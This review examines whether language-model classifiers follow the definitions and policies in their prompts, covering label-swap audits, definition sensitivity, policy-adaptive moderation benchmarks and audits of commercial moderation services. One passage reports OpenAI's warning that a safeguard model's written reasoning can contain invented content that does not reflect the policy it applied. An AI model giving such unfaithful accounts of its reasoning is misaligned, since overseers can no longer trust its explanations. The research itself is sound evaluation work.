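| Collection | Followed reassigned definition | Kept original label | Another label | Invalid answer | Random match |
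|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports (8 labels) | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| Political violence (12 labels) | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

On protest reports, the model followed the reassigned definition slightly less often than random answers would have. But it couldn't be expected to follow the definition every time, since it also made many mistakes with the ordinary codebook. With that codebook, its weighted F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size) was about 0.64 on protests, 0.55 on violence and 0.42 on manifestos.

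The results for the violence reports differed from those for the protest reports. The model kept the original label for only about a fifth of the violence reports, so it did react to the reassigned codebook, but two thirds of its answers matched neither the original mapping nor the reassigned one.

The larger Llama-3.3-70B also usually failed to follow the reassigned definitions. In a test on 200 documents per collection with a single rearrangement, it followed them 24.5% of the time on both sets of news reports and never on the manifestos.

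He and colleagues also swapped labels and got F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on how they built the prompt. One report described a North Korean threat to shell a Christmas tree. The definition of a threat now had the label AID, but the model still answered THREATEN. However, the general instructions in their prompts contradicted the swapped definitions because they still used the old names, as in the instruction to code a "protest to request" as PROTEST. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of these instructions.

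The audit by Mishra and colleagues may have a milder version of this problem, because it changes the label on each entry but not its text. In the BFRS codebook as Halterman and Keith formatted it, the definition of a riot begins "A riot is a violent clash", which reads like an editing mistake under the label ASSASSINATION.

The models in He and colleagues' study did use the definitions when the categories had generic labels instead of familiar names. With these labels, the average F1 was 0.57 for a short codebook, 0.52 for the detailed one, and only 0.15 when the prompt had one labelled example per category and no full definitions.

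### What fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning a model on labelled documents usually makes it more accurate. In Halterman and Keith's experiments, it raised Mistral-7B's F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82. Each training example included the whole codebook, so the model may have learned to use it.

Mishra and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three collections, then repeating the audit with the same documents and rearrangements. Accuracy under the ordinary codebook improved in all six combinations of model and collection. Under the reassigned codebooks, agreement with the original labels also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

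Adherence to the reassigned definitions did not rise reliably. On protest reports it fell for both models, by 3.9 points for Mistral and 3.0 for Llama. In three other combinations of model and dataset, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Adherence clearly rose only for Llama on manifestos, by 2.0 points, and there its agreement with the original labels also rose, by 4.6 points.

The likely reason is that every definition kept the same label throughout training, so a model could learn to predict the label from the text alone. Training on many codebooks that assign different labels to the same document would remove this shortcut. Moderation models that accept a new policy without retraining need similar training.

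The shortcut may do no harm if the definition never changes. But when a team revises its codebook, high accuracy on the old labels is no evidence that the fine-tuned model will follow the revision. The audit doesn't prove that the model will fail to follow it, either, because Mishra and colleagues changed which label went with which definition, and a model that doesn't follow that change might still apply a new exception to a familiar category.

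### Definitions against labelled examples

Many prompts also contain labelled examples, which may support a different rule from the written one. Mishra and colleagues studied prompts that included the training documents most similar to the text being classified, using 8 examples for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence. On the violence reports, adding these examples to the codebook raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77.

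A simple vote among the labels of the same 20 examples, with no language model, scored 0.76. Most of the large improvement in coding therefore came from the labels of similar documents, and little of it can have come from better use of the definitions.

The researchers swapped one pair of labels in each collection so that definitions and examples could conflict: "protest" and "rally"; "assassination" and "terrorism"; and support for welfare and support for environmental protection. They made the swap in the definitions, in the examples, or in both. The table gives Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the test documents, scored against the labels that the definitions in the prompt required.

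| Definitions | Examples | Protests | Violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Original | Swapped | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Swapped | Original | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

With swapped definitions and the original examples, F1 on the protest reports was 0.22. When the researchers changed only the examples' labels to match the swapped definitions, it rose to 0.57. Scores for manifestos moved less, partly because the two swapped categories cover only about 18% of those documents, compared with 87% of the protest reports.

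The definitions did have some influence of their own. The researchers swapped the example labels for the two categories and measured how many of the test documents that Llama-3.3-70B had originally put in one category moved to the other. For protest reports, 69% moved when the prompt contained only examples, and 20% moved when it also contained the original codebook. The codebook made much less difference for violence reports, where the share fell from 89% to 79%.

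A further control replaced the familiar names with neutral identifiers while the definitions and examples still disagreed. Mistral-7B's score for following the swapped definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48 on protests but only from 0.37 to 0.40 on violence. The model had therefore relied heavily on the names for protests, while the examples seem to have mattered more for violence. A team that revises a definition in its prompt should also relabel the prompt's examples, or the model may keep applying the old definition.

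### Comparing definitions that researchers use

Many political scientists disagree about whether a strike is a protest. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on disagreements like this one. The study gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) four or five published definitions for each of six concepts. For each text, a model had to answer INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or, if the text lacked a fact the definition needs, such as the size of a crowd, INDETERMINATE.

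Let *y*(*u*, *d*) be the model's label for text *u* when the prompt contains definition *d*. For *N* texts, the disagreement between two definitions is

δ(*d*, *d′*) = (number of texts with *y*(*u*, *d*) ≠ *y*(*u*, *d′*)) / *N*.

Definition sensitivity is the average of δ over all pairs of competing definitions. Protest has ten such pairs, and every other concept has six. Some labels would change even if the prompt only reworded the same definition, so the researchers paraphrased some of the definitions twice and averaged δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition. They call this average the paraphrase floor.

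The table gives both measures in percent, in the order Gemma, Qwen, Sonnet.

| Concept | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 44.1 / 47.1 | 5.6 / 8.7 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 40.3 / 48.6 | 11.7 / 15.2 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 22.1 / 38.8 | 13.8 / 10.9 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 5.0 / 2.9 | 1.6 / 2.2 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 30.4 / 21.0 | 7.6 / 11.8 / 11.8 |
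| Fake news | 17.2 / 14.3 / 61.0 | 9.7 / 4.9 / 22.2 |

Sensitivity ranged from 2.9% to 61.0% and the floor from 1.4% to 22.2%. In all 18 combinations of concept and model, changing the definition altered between 1.8 and 7.0 times as many labels as rewording it. The models were therefore responding to the content of the definitions, not just their wording.

The definition given to a model matters to anyone who counts events. Every model labelled the same 3,249 texts under five definitions of protest. The share labelled as protests ranged from 5.5% for Qwen with the strictest definition to 72.0% for Sonnet with the broadest.

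The paraphrase floor includes any randomness in the model. Sonnet ran without a setting that would make its answers repeatable. When the researchers repeated some of the assassination prompts unchanged, 12.2% of the labels changed. That is about the same as Sonnet's paraphrase floor for assassination, so the rewording itself may have had no effect there.

The figures also depend on which texts the researchers chose. They deliberately included borderline protests and assassinations, but drew the hate speech texts at random from a set of online comments. No model labelled more than 3.3% of those comments as hate speech under any definition, so changing the definition could change only a few labels. The low sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that definitions of hate speech are nearly interchangeable, and Bunovska's relabelling of HateCheck showed that they aren't.

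### Why the 61% for fake news is misleading

Sensitivity in the study was highest for Sonnet on fake news, but we can learn almost nothing from this result about how the definitions apply to individual texts. The texts were single-sentence claims, which don't contain the facts about the news outlet that some of the definitions depend on. Sonnet responded by giving nearly every text the same label under most of the definitions.

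The label was EXCLUDE for almost every text under one definition and INDETERMINATE for almost every text under two others. Under the fourth, Sonnet's label depended on the batch. The researchers had sent the 600 texts in twelve batches of 50, and Sonnet labelled every text in four batches INDETERMINATE and every text in the other eight EXCLUDE.

These defaults are enough to reproduce the published figure. Call the definitions A (always EXCLUDE), B and C (always INDETERMINATE) and M (mixed).

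- A disagrees with B and with C on all the texts.
- M disagrees with A on a third of the texts, and with B and with C on two thirds.
- B and C never disagree.

The average over the six pairs is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/6, or about 61%.

The paraphrase floor of 22.2% has the same cause. Sonnet labelled every text EXCLUDE under both paraphrases of definition M. The labels from the original wording therefore differed from those of each paraphrase on a third of the texts, while the two paraphrases produced identical labels, so the average disagreement was (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3. When the researchers resent one of the four odd batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to EXCLUDE. In effect, the experiment had twelve observations instead of 600. Sending each text separately would have avoided this problem, but the claims would still have lacked the facts needed to apply the definitions.

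### When a changed label is a correct one

Definition sensitivity counts changed labels, whether or not the changes are correct. The fake news result is an extreme case of this general limitation. Mamaev and colleagues make no claim about how accurate the labels were.

The researchers give four examples in which the definition determines the answer. In one, about a dozen people protested outside a high school to demand a school board member's resignation. All three models included the event under ACLED's definition, which a dozen people are enough to meet. They excluded it under the definition from another dataset, Mass Mobilization, citing its minimum of 50 people. In another example, militants stabbed a government minister, who survived. The models counted this as an assassination under the Global Terrorism Database's definition, but not under a version limited to successful attacks. The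 researchers picked these examples to illustrate how one clause can change a label, so the examples don't show how often the models get such cases right.

The two assassination definitions also allow a larger-scale check. Any text that meets the version for successful attacks must also meet the ordinary version, because the first only adds a requirement. This is a metamorphic relation, which can be tested without knowing the correct label of any text. Of the texts that a model included under the stricter version, it included between 90.4% and 95.5% under the ordinary one. The model must have mislabeled the remaining 4.5% to 9.6% under at least one of the definitions.

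A revision of the CCC codebook allows a similar check. The 2024 edition is stricter than the 2021 edition and no longer covers labour strikes. When the 2024 edition replaced the 2021 edition, Gemma changed 264 texts from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE and only 10 the other way, and the other two models' changes were about as one-sided. However, a model that excluded random texts whenever a definition became stricter would pass both checks. Ruling this out requires confirming that the newly excluded texts are the ones about strikes.

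In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models deliberately wrong definitions of toxicity or hate speech, taken from other datasets, and compared the models' answers with reference labels. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's identity, the share of texts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions, such as one of toxic behaviour in video games, it was 9 to 13 points too high.

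The models' stated confidence averaged 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with wrong definitions. A low-confidence alarm would therefore not detect that a team had pasted in the wrong policy or that the right policy had a gap.

Casanova and colleagues also found that adding definitions or examples to a prompt corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made when given just the name of the task. For mistakes made with more than 90% confidence, the figure was 20.8%. They attribute these low rates to concepts that the models acquired in training. They also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Consistent with this attribution, models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets).

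But a "mistake" here means disagreement with the reference label, which may depart from the definition. One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the right ones, 82.6% against 82.0%, and the researchers note that the labels may fit some other formulation better than the official one. The 34.8% figure therefore probably overstates how much the models depart from the definitions they are given.

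### Why the two audits seem to disagree

Mishra and colleagues found that models mostly ignore a changed definition, while Mamaev and colleagues found that models respond to one. Both results can be right because the definition conflicted with different things in the two experiments.

In the reassignment audit, the model has to answer with a label such as RALLY, whose ordinary meaning conflicts with the definition given. In the sensitivity study, the model answers INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or INDETERMINATE, which have no particular connection to protests or terrorism. It can therefore adjust the boundary of "protest" without calling a protest something else. Most real codebook changes adjust a category's boundary in this way, so the sensitivity study is closer to what a researcher usually needs from a model.

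It is also odd to instruct a model to use a familiar name for something else. A human annotator whose codebook described riots under the heading "assassination" would probably report a typing error. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four older models deliberately wrong definitions. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it, and the researchers defined "contradiction" as a case in which the second sentence must be true if the first is. The three smaller models answered anyway, but GPT-4 similarly declined because the definitions conflicted. An adherence score would count that refusal as a failure, although many researchers would find the warning useful.

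Low adherence in a reassignment test may thus partly reflect a sensible resistance to nonsensical instructions. But this can't easily explain the fine-tuning result, because the instructions were equally odd before and after fine-tuning, and agreement with the original labels still rose every time.

The audit's fine-tuned models were also smaller and from an earlier generation, with 7 and 8 billion parameters compared with about 30 billion for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Size alone doesn't explain the gap in results, since Llama-3.3-70B also did badly on reassigned manifestos. Separating the effect of the model from that of the test would require running both experiments on the same models.

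### Newer models and invented names

An experiment can use invented category names, so that familiar names don't influence the model and the definitions don't look like mistakes. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. Lin called the four categories "tomil", "varek", "selmo" and "drava", so a model could tell them apart only by their definitions.

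Without definitions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With definitions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), both scored 100%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 52.5%. The test used 48 messages and a single task, but it shows that strong models can apply a definition without help from the category's name. It didn't test whether they would follow a definition paired with a familiar but wrong name.

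Requiring a written explanation before the label also helped in Lin's test, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77% to 98%. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, likewise found that reasoning models were better than others at following guidelines for marking diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts. But for the small models that He and colleagues tested, step-by-step reasoning lowered the average F1 on the main task from 0.63 to 0.48. Definitions don't always help small models either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Martins dos Santos (2026) found that adding them made Llama-3-8B's answers to HateCheck less consistent, though this may have been partly due to the set-up.

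Lin also created a conflict between two sets of definitions. Developers often give a model a template for its output, with a short description of each field, and some put category definitions there. Lin kept the correct definitions in the system prompt and put a second set, attached to the wrong names, in the template. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 100% to 93%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7%, while GPT-5.4 was unaffected. A similar conflict could arise by accident if a team updates its definition in one place and forgets an old copy in another. Testing the system prompt alone would not reveal the problem, so the team has to test the complete request it sends to the model.

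## Moderation models that read the policy at run time

When a platform revises its policy, a classifier trained on the old labels keeps applying the old rule until someone relabels the data and retrains it. A policy-conditioned classifier reads the written policy along with each post, so in principle editing the policy is enough to change the rule it applies. If the small social network decided to protect professions, this classifier should start flagging "all lawyers are parasites" the same day.

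Most earlier moderation models apply a fixed list of harms learned in training, such as the 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard. Piao, Yan and colleagues note in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) that users can exempt a category but must retrain the model to change the structure of the list. Developers still build models like these, as well as models that read a policy at run time. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a classifier that gets no policy at run time with six models that read the same 14-category policy in their prompts.

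Two of those six are gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI released in October 2025. They are versions of its open-weight gpt-oss language models, further trained to label text under whatever policy the user supplies.

### Right under every policy at once

The first published scores are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the main test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them. The table gives this multi-policy accuracy in percent, along with F1 scores on a 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. Safety Reasoner is an internal OpenAI model.

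| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score understates accuracy on individual policies because it requires the model to be right under every policy in a prompt. A model that is right 90% of the time under each of seven policies, with independent errors, is right under all seven only 0.9^7 = 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each prompt contained, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. If errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 77% per policy with three policies and about 96% with twenty. However, errors tend to cluster on difficult texts, which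 raises the joint score for a given accuracy per policy.

Strict scoring also enlarges the differences between models. The larger safeguard model beats the gpt-oss model it came from by 13.8 points, but with seven independent policies, that gap would correspond to roughly 90% versus 85% accuracy on each policy.

Even a high multi-policy score wouldn't prove that a model reads the policies. As in the codebook experiments, only cases whose correct label changes with the policy can test that.

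OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Because Safety Reasoner is slow, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to send to it. This can reduce flexibility, because if the small classifier never selects insults to lawyers, rewriting Safety Reasoner's policy will have no effect on how those insults are handled. The written reasoning also doesn't prove that the model followed the policy, since OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

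### How PolicyShiftBench changes the correct label

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PolicyShiftBench, a test in which the image stays the same and the policy changes. They constructed each case in four steps.

1. Three vision-language models answer 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a recognisable face or an identity card. The majority answer becomes an attribute of the image. Attributes record visible facts and not whether the image is acceptable.
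2. The researchers write each policy twice, as English text for the tested model to read and as an executable rule that computes the correct label from the attributes.
3. They combine seven policies in one prompt, one for each risk category: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious taboos, privacy, and text within images. The correct answer is "block" if any of the seven rules blocks the image.
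4. They select images for which changing one policy reverses the correct answer.

The table shows how this works for the three privacy policies in the test. It gives each rule and its result for three invented images, assuming the images violate none of the other six policies.

| | Social media | Street-view maps | Identity checks at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the image shows | An identity or bank card, or contact details | Any of those, a recognisable face or a number plate | No identity or bank card |
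| Selfie | Pass | Block | Block |
| Car with a readable plate | Pass | Block | Block |
| Bank card on a table | Block | Block | Pass |

The finished benchmark has 28 policies and 2,000 cases, with half the cases labelled "block" and half "pass". The cases use 265 images, so each image appears with about 7.5 prompts on average, and all but three of the images appear in both "block" and "pass" cases. Sixteen of the policies also appear in the training data for the researchers' own model. The researchers held out the other twelve to test how the model handles policies it has never seen.

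### The Policy Shift Score

The researchers score these reversals with the Policy Shift Score, or PSS. For an image *x* and a risk category *c*, they collect all the cases that test *x* under a policy from *c*. Two of these cases form a flip pair if their correct labels differ. The score for the group is

*s*(*x*, *c*) = (number of flip pairs with both answers correct) / (number of flip pairs).

The PSS is the plain average of *s*(*x*, *c*) over all groups that contain at least one flip pair. Each group counts equally, so an image with many policies doesn't dominate the result.

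Every flip pair joins one "block" case to one "pass" case. The group score therefore equals the share of "block" cases the model gets right multiplied by the share of "pass" cases it gets right. Suppose two policies block an image and a third allows it. A model that blocks the image under only one of the first two policies and passes it under the third scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer for an image scores 0. Flipping a coin for every case would score 0.25 on average, as it would on two-sentence contrast pairs.

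### Good ordinary scores, poor paired scores

The table shows average results over the familiar and held-out policies. The first two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking every image | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Flipping a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
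| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Song and colleagues describe F1 scores around 60 as nontrivial, but a model that blocks everything scores 66.7 on a balanced test, which is higher than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 61.0. Qwen's published scores imply that it blocked about 97% of the cases with familiar policies, which is another trivial way to pass.

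On the held-out policies, the model blocked only about 60% of the cases, so it wasn't giving one answer to everything, yet its PSS was 2.7. It must have been blocking some images and passing others with little regard to the policy. The PSS distinguishes this behaviour from guessing, which would score about 25, whereas accuracy is near 50% for both.

By the same standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also kept its answer too often when the policy changed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly responded to the policy, but on average they got about half of the flip pairs wrong. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.5-35B's PSS from 18.6 to 29.8 but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds.

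### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after two rounds of further training. The first round used 3,000 examples, each with an image, a set of policies and the correct answer. The researchers shuffled the order and numbering of the policies so the model couldn't rely on their positions.

For the second round, they made 1,908 matched pairs. Both members of a pair have the same image, but one prompt (*q*⁺) contains a policy that blocks it and the other (*q*⁻) contains one that allows it. As well as rewarding correct answers, the training adds a penalty that compares the two prompts:

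*L* = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block | *q*⁺) − *s*(block | *q*⁻)]).

Here *s* is the model's score for answering "block", and *m* is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when the "block" score is at least *m* higher under the blocking policy than under the other. Because both prompts contain the same image, the model can't achieve this by recognising something risky in it.

The model's average F1 was 72.9 before the second round. Training on the matched pairs raised it to 76.9 with this penalty but lowered it to 59.2 without the penalty. The next table separates the two groups of policies.

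| | Familiar policies: accuracy | Familiar policies: PSS | Held-out policies: accuracy | Held-out policies: PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| After the first round | 88.3 | 83.1 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| After matched pairs | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |

Most of the rise in average PSS from 4.8 to 72.1 came from the first round, which brought it to 70.3. The matched pairs lowered the model's score on familiar policies and raised it on held-out ones. The improvement looks smaller when compared with ordinary training without the shuffling, which reached about 67 on the held-out policies. The researchers repeated the evaluations but not the training, so a difference of three points could be due to the random seed.

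Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for this test, labelled more of the held-out cases correctly than PolicyShiftGuard-7B. The trained model's largest failure was on the bank's privacy policy, where it labelled 15.3% of cases correctly, compared with Gemini's 92.0%. All four privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard-7B's training data block identity documents, whereas the bank's policy blocks everything else. The model had apparently learned to block identity documents and kept doing so when the policy required the opposite.

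The held-out PSS probably leaves out this failure. Privacy has only one held-out policy, so its images have no second policy to form a flip pair. The same is true of nudity and text within images, and the three categories make up 294 of the 1,000 held-out cases. A team that used the PSS alone could fail to notice that its model almost never follows a particular policy.

*CoPE* (2025) describes another moderation model with similar training, a text model trained on contradictory policies that require different labels for the same content. Its developers warn that this works only if the policies are clear, because otherwise the model can get the labels right by learning what generally seems objectionable. To find unclear passages, they had a language model rewrite each policy, labelled content under both versions, and reviewed the disagreements by hand.

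*Shieldstral* (2026) pairs one text with two similar categories, so that the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. For *SingGuard* (2026), Ant Group edited existing rules, for example by adding an exemption, and relabelled the same content to match. The resulting model was 74.2% accurate under changed rules, compared with 64.7% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

### How reliable the image labels are

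PolicyShiftBench applies its rules without error to get each label, but the image attributes it applies them to may be wrong. If all three models overlook a distant number plate, the street-view rule returns "pass", and a tested model that notices the plate loses a point. The three models gave the same answer to 97.5% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that they got the hard ones right, because for most images the answer to most of the 53 questions is an obvious "no".

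Song and colleagues also had people check the cases. Reviewers who saw the recorded answer judged 95% of the labels reasonable, though seeing an answer makes it easier to accept. People who saw only the image and the policies were right 88% of the time on familiar policies and 90% on held-out ones. If their errors were independent, they would get both cases in a flip pair right about 77% to 81% of the time. The researchers report no human PSS, but this rough estimate suggests that the score of 72.1 is closer to human performance than to a typical untrained model's.

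The policies are more uniform than real ones. Each has the same layout (a context, a principle, a list of blocked conditions and a list of allowed ones), and all use the same attributes, so a "held-out" policy is a new combination of familiar parts. A real moderation policy may use vague words such as "excessive", and it rarely lists everything it allows.

For their earlier benchmark, SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues had people rather than machines label images under five policies. The policies range from one that allows every image to one that forbids kissing. Human labelling limited the benchmark to 62 pairs of images.

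### Policies for text

PolicyShiftBench can't test gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text. The closest equivalent for text is *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), which labels the same 2,000 texts under rules for four settings. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for esports chat forbid only insults based on gender. GPT-4.1's precision, the share of flagged texts that break the rules, was 0.72 under the review rules and 0.51 under the chat rules.

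The researchers suggest that models react to offensive words even where the rules permit them. That is plausible, but general insults are the most common offence in the data, so permitting them leaves fewer violations to find. This lowers a model's precision even if it raises no more false alarms. Scoring the same text under both sets of rules, as the PSS does for images, would help separate the two explanations.

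*LPG* (2026) describes a simpler test that a team could run on its own policy. The tester deletes only the rule that a text violates, and the verdict should then change to "safe". With Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, the verdict changed for 64% of texts, and for 82% when the model reasoned step by step. With DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply user-written policies, it changed for only 36%, so specialised training doesn't guarantee that a verdict depends on the right rule. A model that seldom flags anything could do well on this test, so the tester should also check that the model flagged the text before the deletion.

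gpt-oss-safeguard does appear in the largest of these text benchmarks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, paired 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies each. The simplest version has independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites everything in invented terms so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation violates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

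| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

If errors were independent under strict scoring, GPT-5.5's scores would imply about 96% accuracy per rule on both of the first two versions and 94% on the third. Its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is therefore about what a longer list of rules would produce by itself. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives a fall from 94% to 87% per rule, so exceptions and conditions did reduce its accuracy.

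That model recovered on the second version when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the relevant parts of the policy. A team could split its own policy the same way, but it would have to run many more queries, and someone would first have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

Some mistakes resembled those that HateCheck finds in much older classifiers. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a statement it had only quoted or denied. Models also applied exceptions because a single phrase matched, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't hold.

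Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the results. Small error rates have large effects under exact scoring. If 2% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, about 28% of the 16-rule cases and 49% of the 33-rule cases would contain at least one wrong label. The low scores on the hardest version may partly reflect such errors.

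Models look much better when measured by ordinary F1 on unfamiliar policies. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies from 20 categories held out of training, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.7. But WildGuard, which classifies by a fixed list of harms, scored 77.5 on the same test. A model can evidently get most of these labels right without applying the supplied policy, so a benchmark with new policies doesn't necessarily measure whether a model follows them.

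More reasoning did not always help. In the same test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's F1 fell to 77.7 at its highest reasoning setting. But on SafePyramid, more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on the policies with invented terms.

### A policy revision on real posts

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a policy revision with 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu. Expert moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk for hostility between men and women. Adding exemptions to the policy changed the correct level for 10,000 posts.

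The researchers compared a Qwen3.5 model that read the policy in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on labelled posts. Averaged over the four levels, the prompted model's recall (the share of posts at each level that it identified) fell from about 50% to 46% after the policy revision. The fine-tuned model's recall fell further, from 77% to 66%. A model that ignored the revision completely would have dropped to a little over 61%, so the fine-tuned model seems to have adapted only slightly. It was still far more accurate than the prompted model, so a team choosing between the two would have done better with the outdated classifier, at least until further revisions accumulated.

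Lu and colleagues' system, CaseLaw, finds up to 16 similar posts in a library of past decisions and takes a vote among their labels. After the revision, the researchers updated the labels in the library without retraining, and average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. The comparison with the prompted and fine-tuned models favours CaseLaw because those models did not receive the revised labels. Somebody also has to relabel the affected cases every time the policy changes, and if moderators misread the new exemptions, the system will repeat their mistake.

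## Audits of deployed systems from outside

An outside auditor can usually only query the finished classifier, while the team that built it can also look through its training data and labels. Researchers call testing a system only through queries a black-box audit. The auditor may have a published policy to compare the outputs with, but companies normally keep the training data and the annotators' instructions secret. The HateCheck tests of Perspective and SiftNinja were small black-box audits.

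Services that sell moderation to other companies are the easiest to audit, because anyone with an account can send them text. The main obstacles are speed and cost. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five such services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). Perspective accepted one query a second, and one experiment on Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests.

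Social networks are harder to audit because test posts could reach real users. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, surveyed the 43 largest platforms for user-generated content. Only Reddit and the live-streaming site Twitch met their two requirements: adjustable moderation tools and a closed area for testing. They chose Twitch, which banned their bots so often that they needed 30 developer accounts.

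### Five services, four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. In three experiments, they measured error rates, swapped the names of groups, and estimated how much each word contributed to a score.

The texts came from four labelled datasets. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written sentences, many of them hateful without any slur. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) also focuses on implied hate and stereotypes, but in real posts. HateXplain has short, explicit posts, and Civil Comments has longer comments written by people. The table gives, in percent, each service's false positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flagged) and then its false negative rate (the share of hateful texts it missed).

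| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
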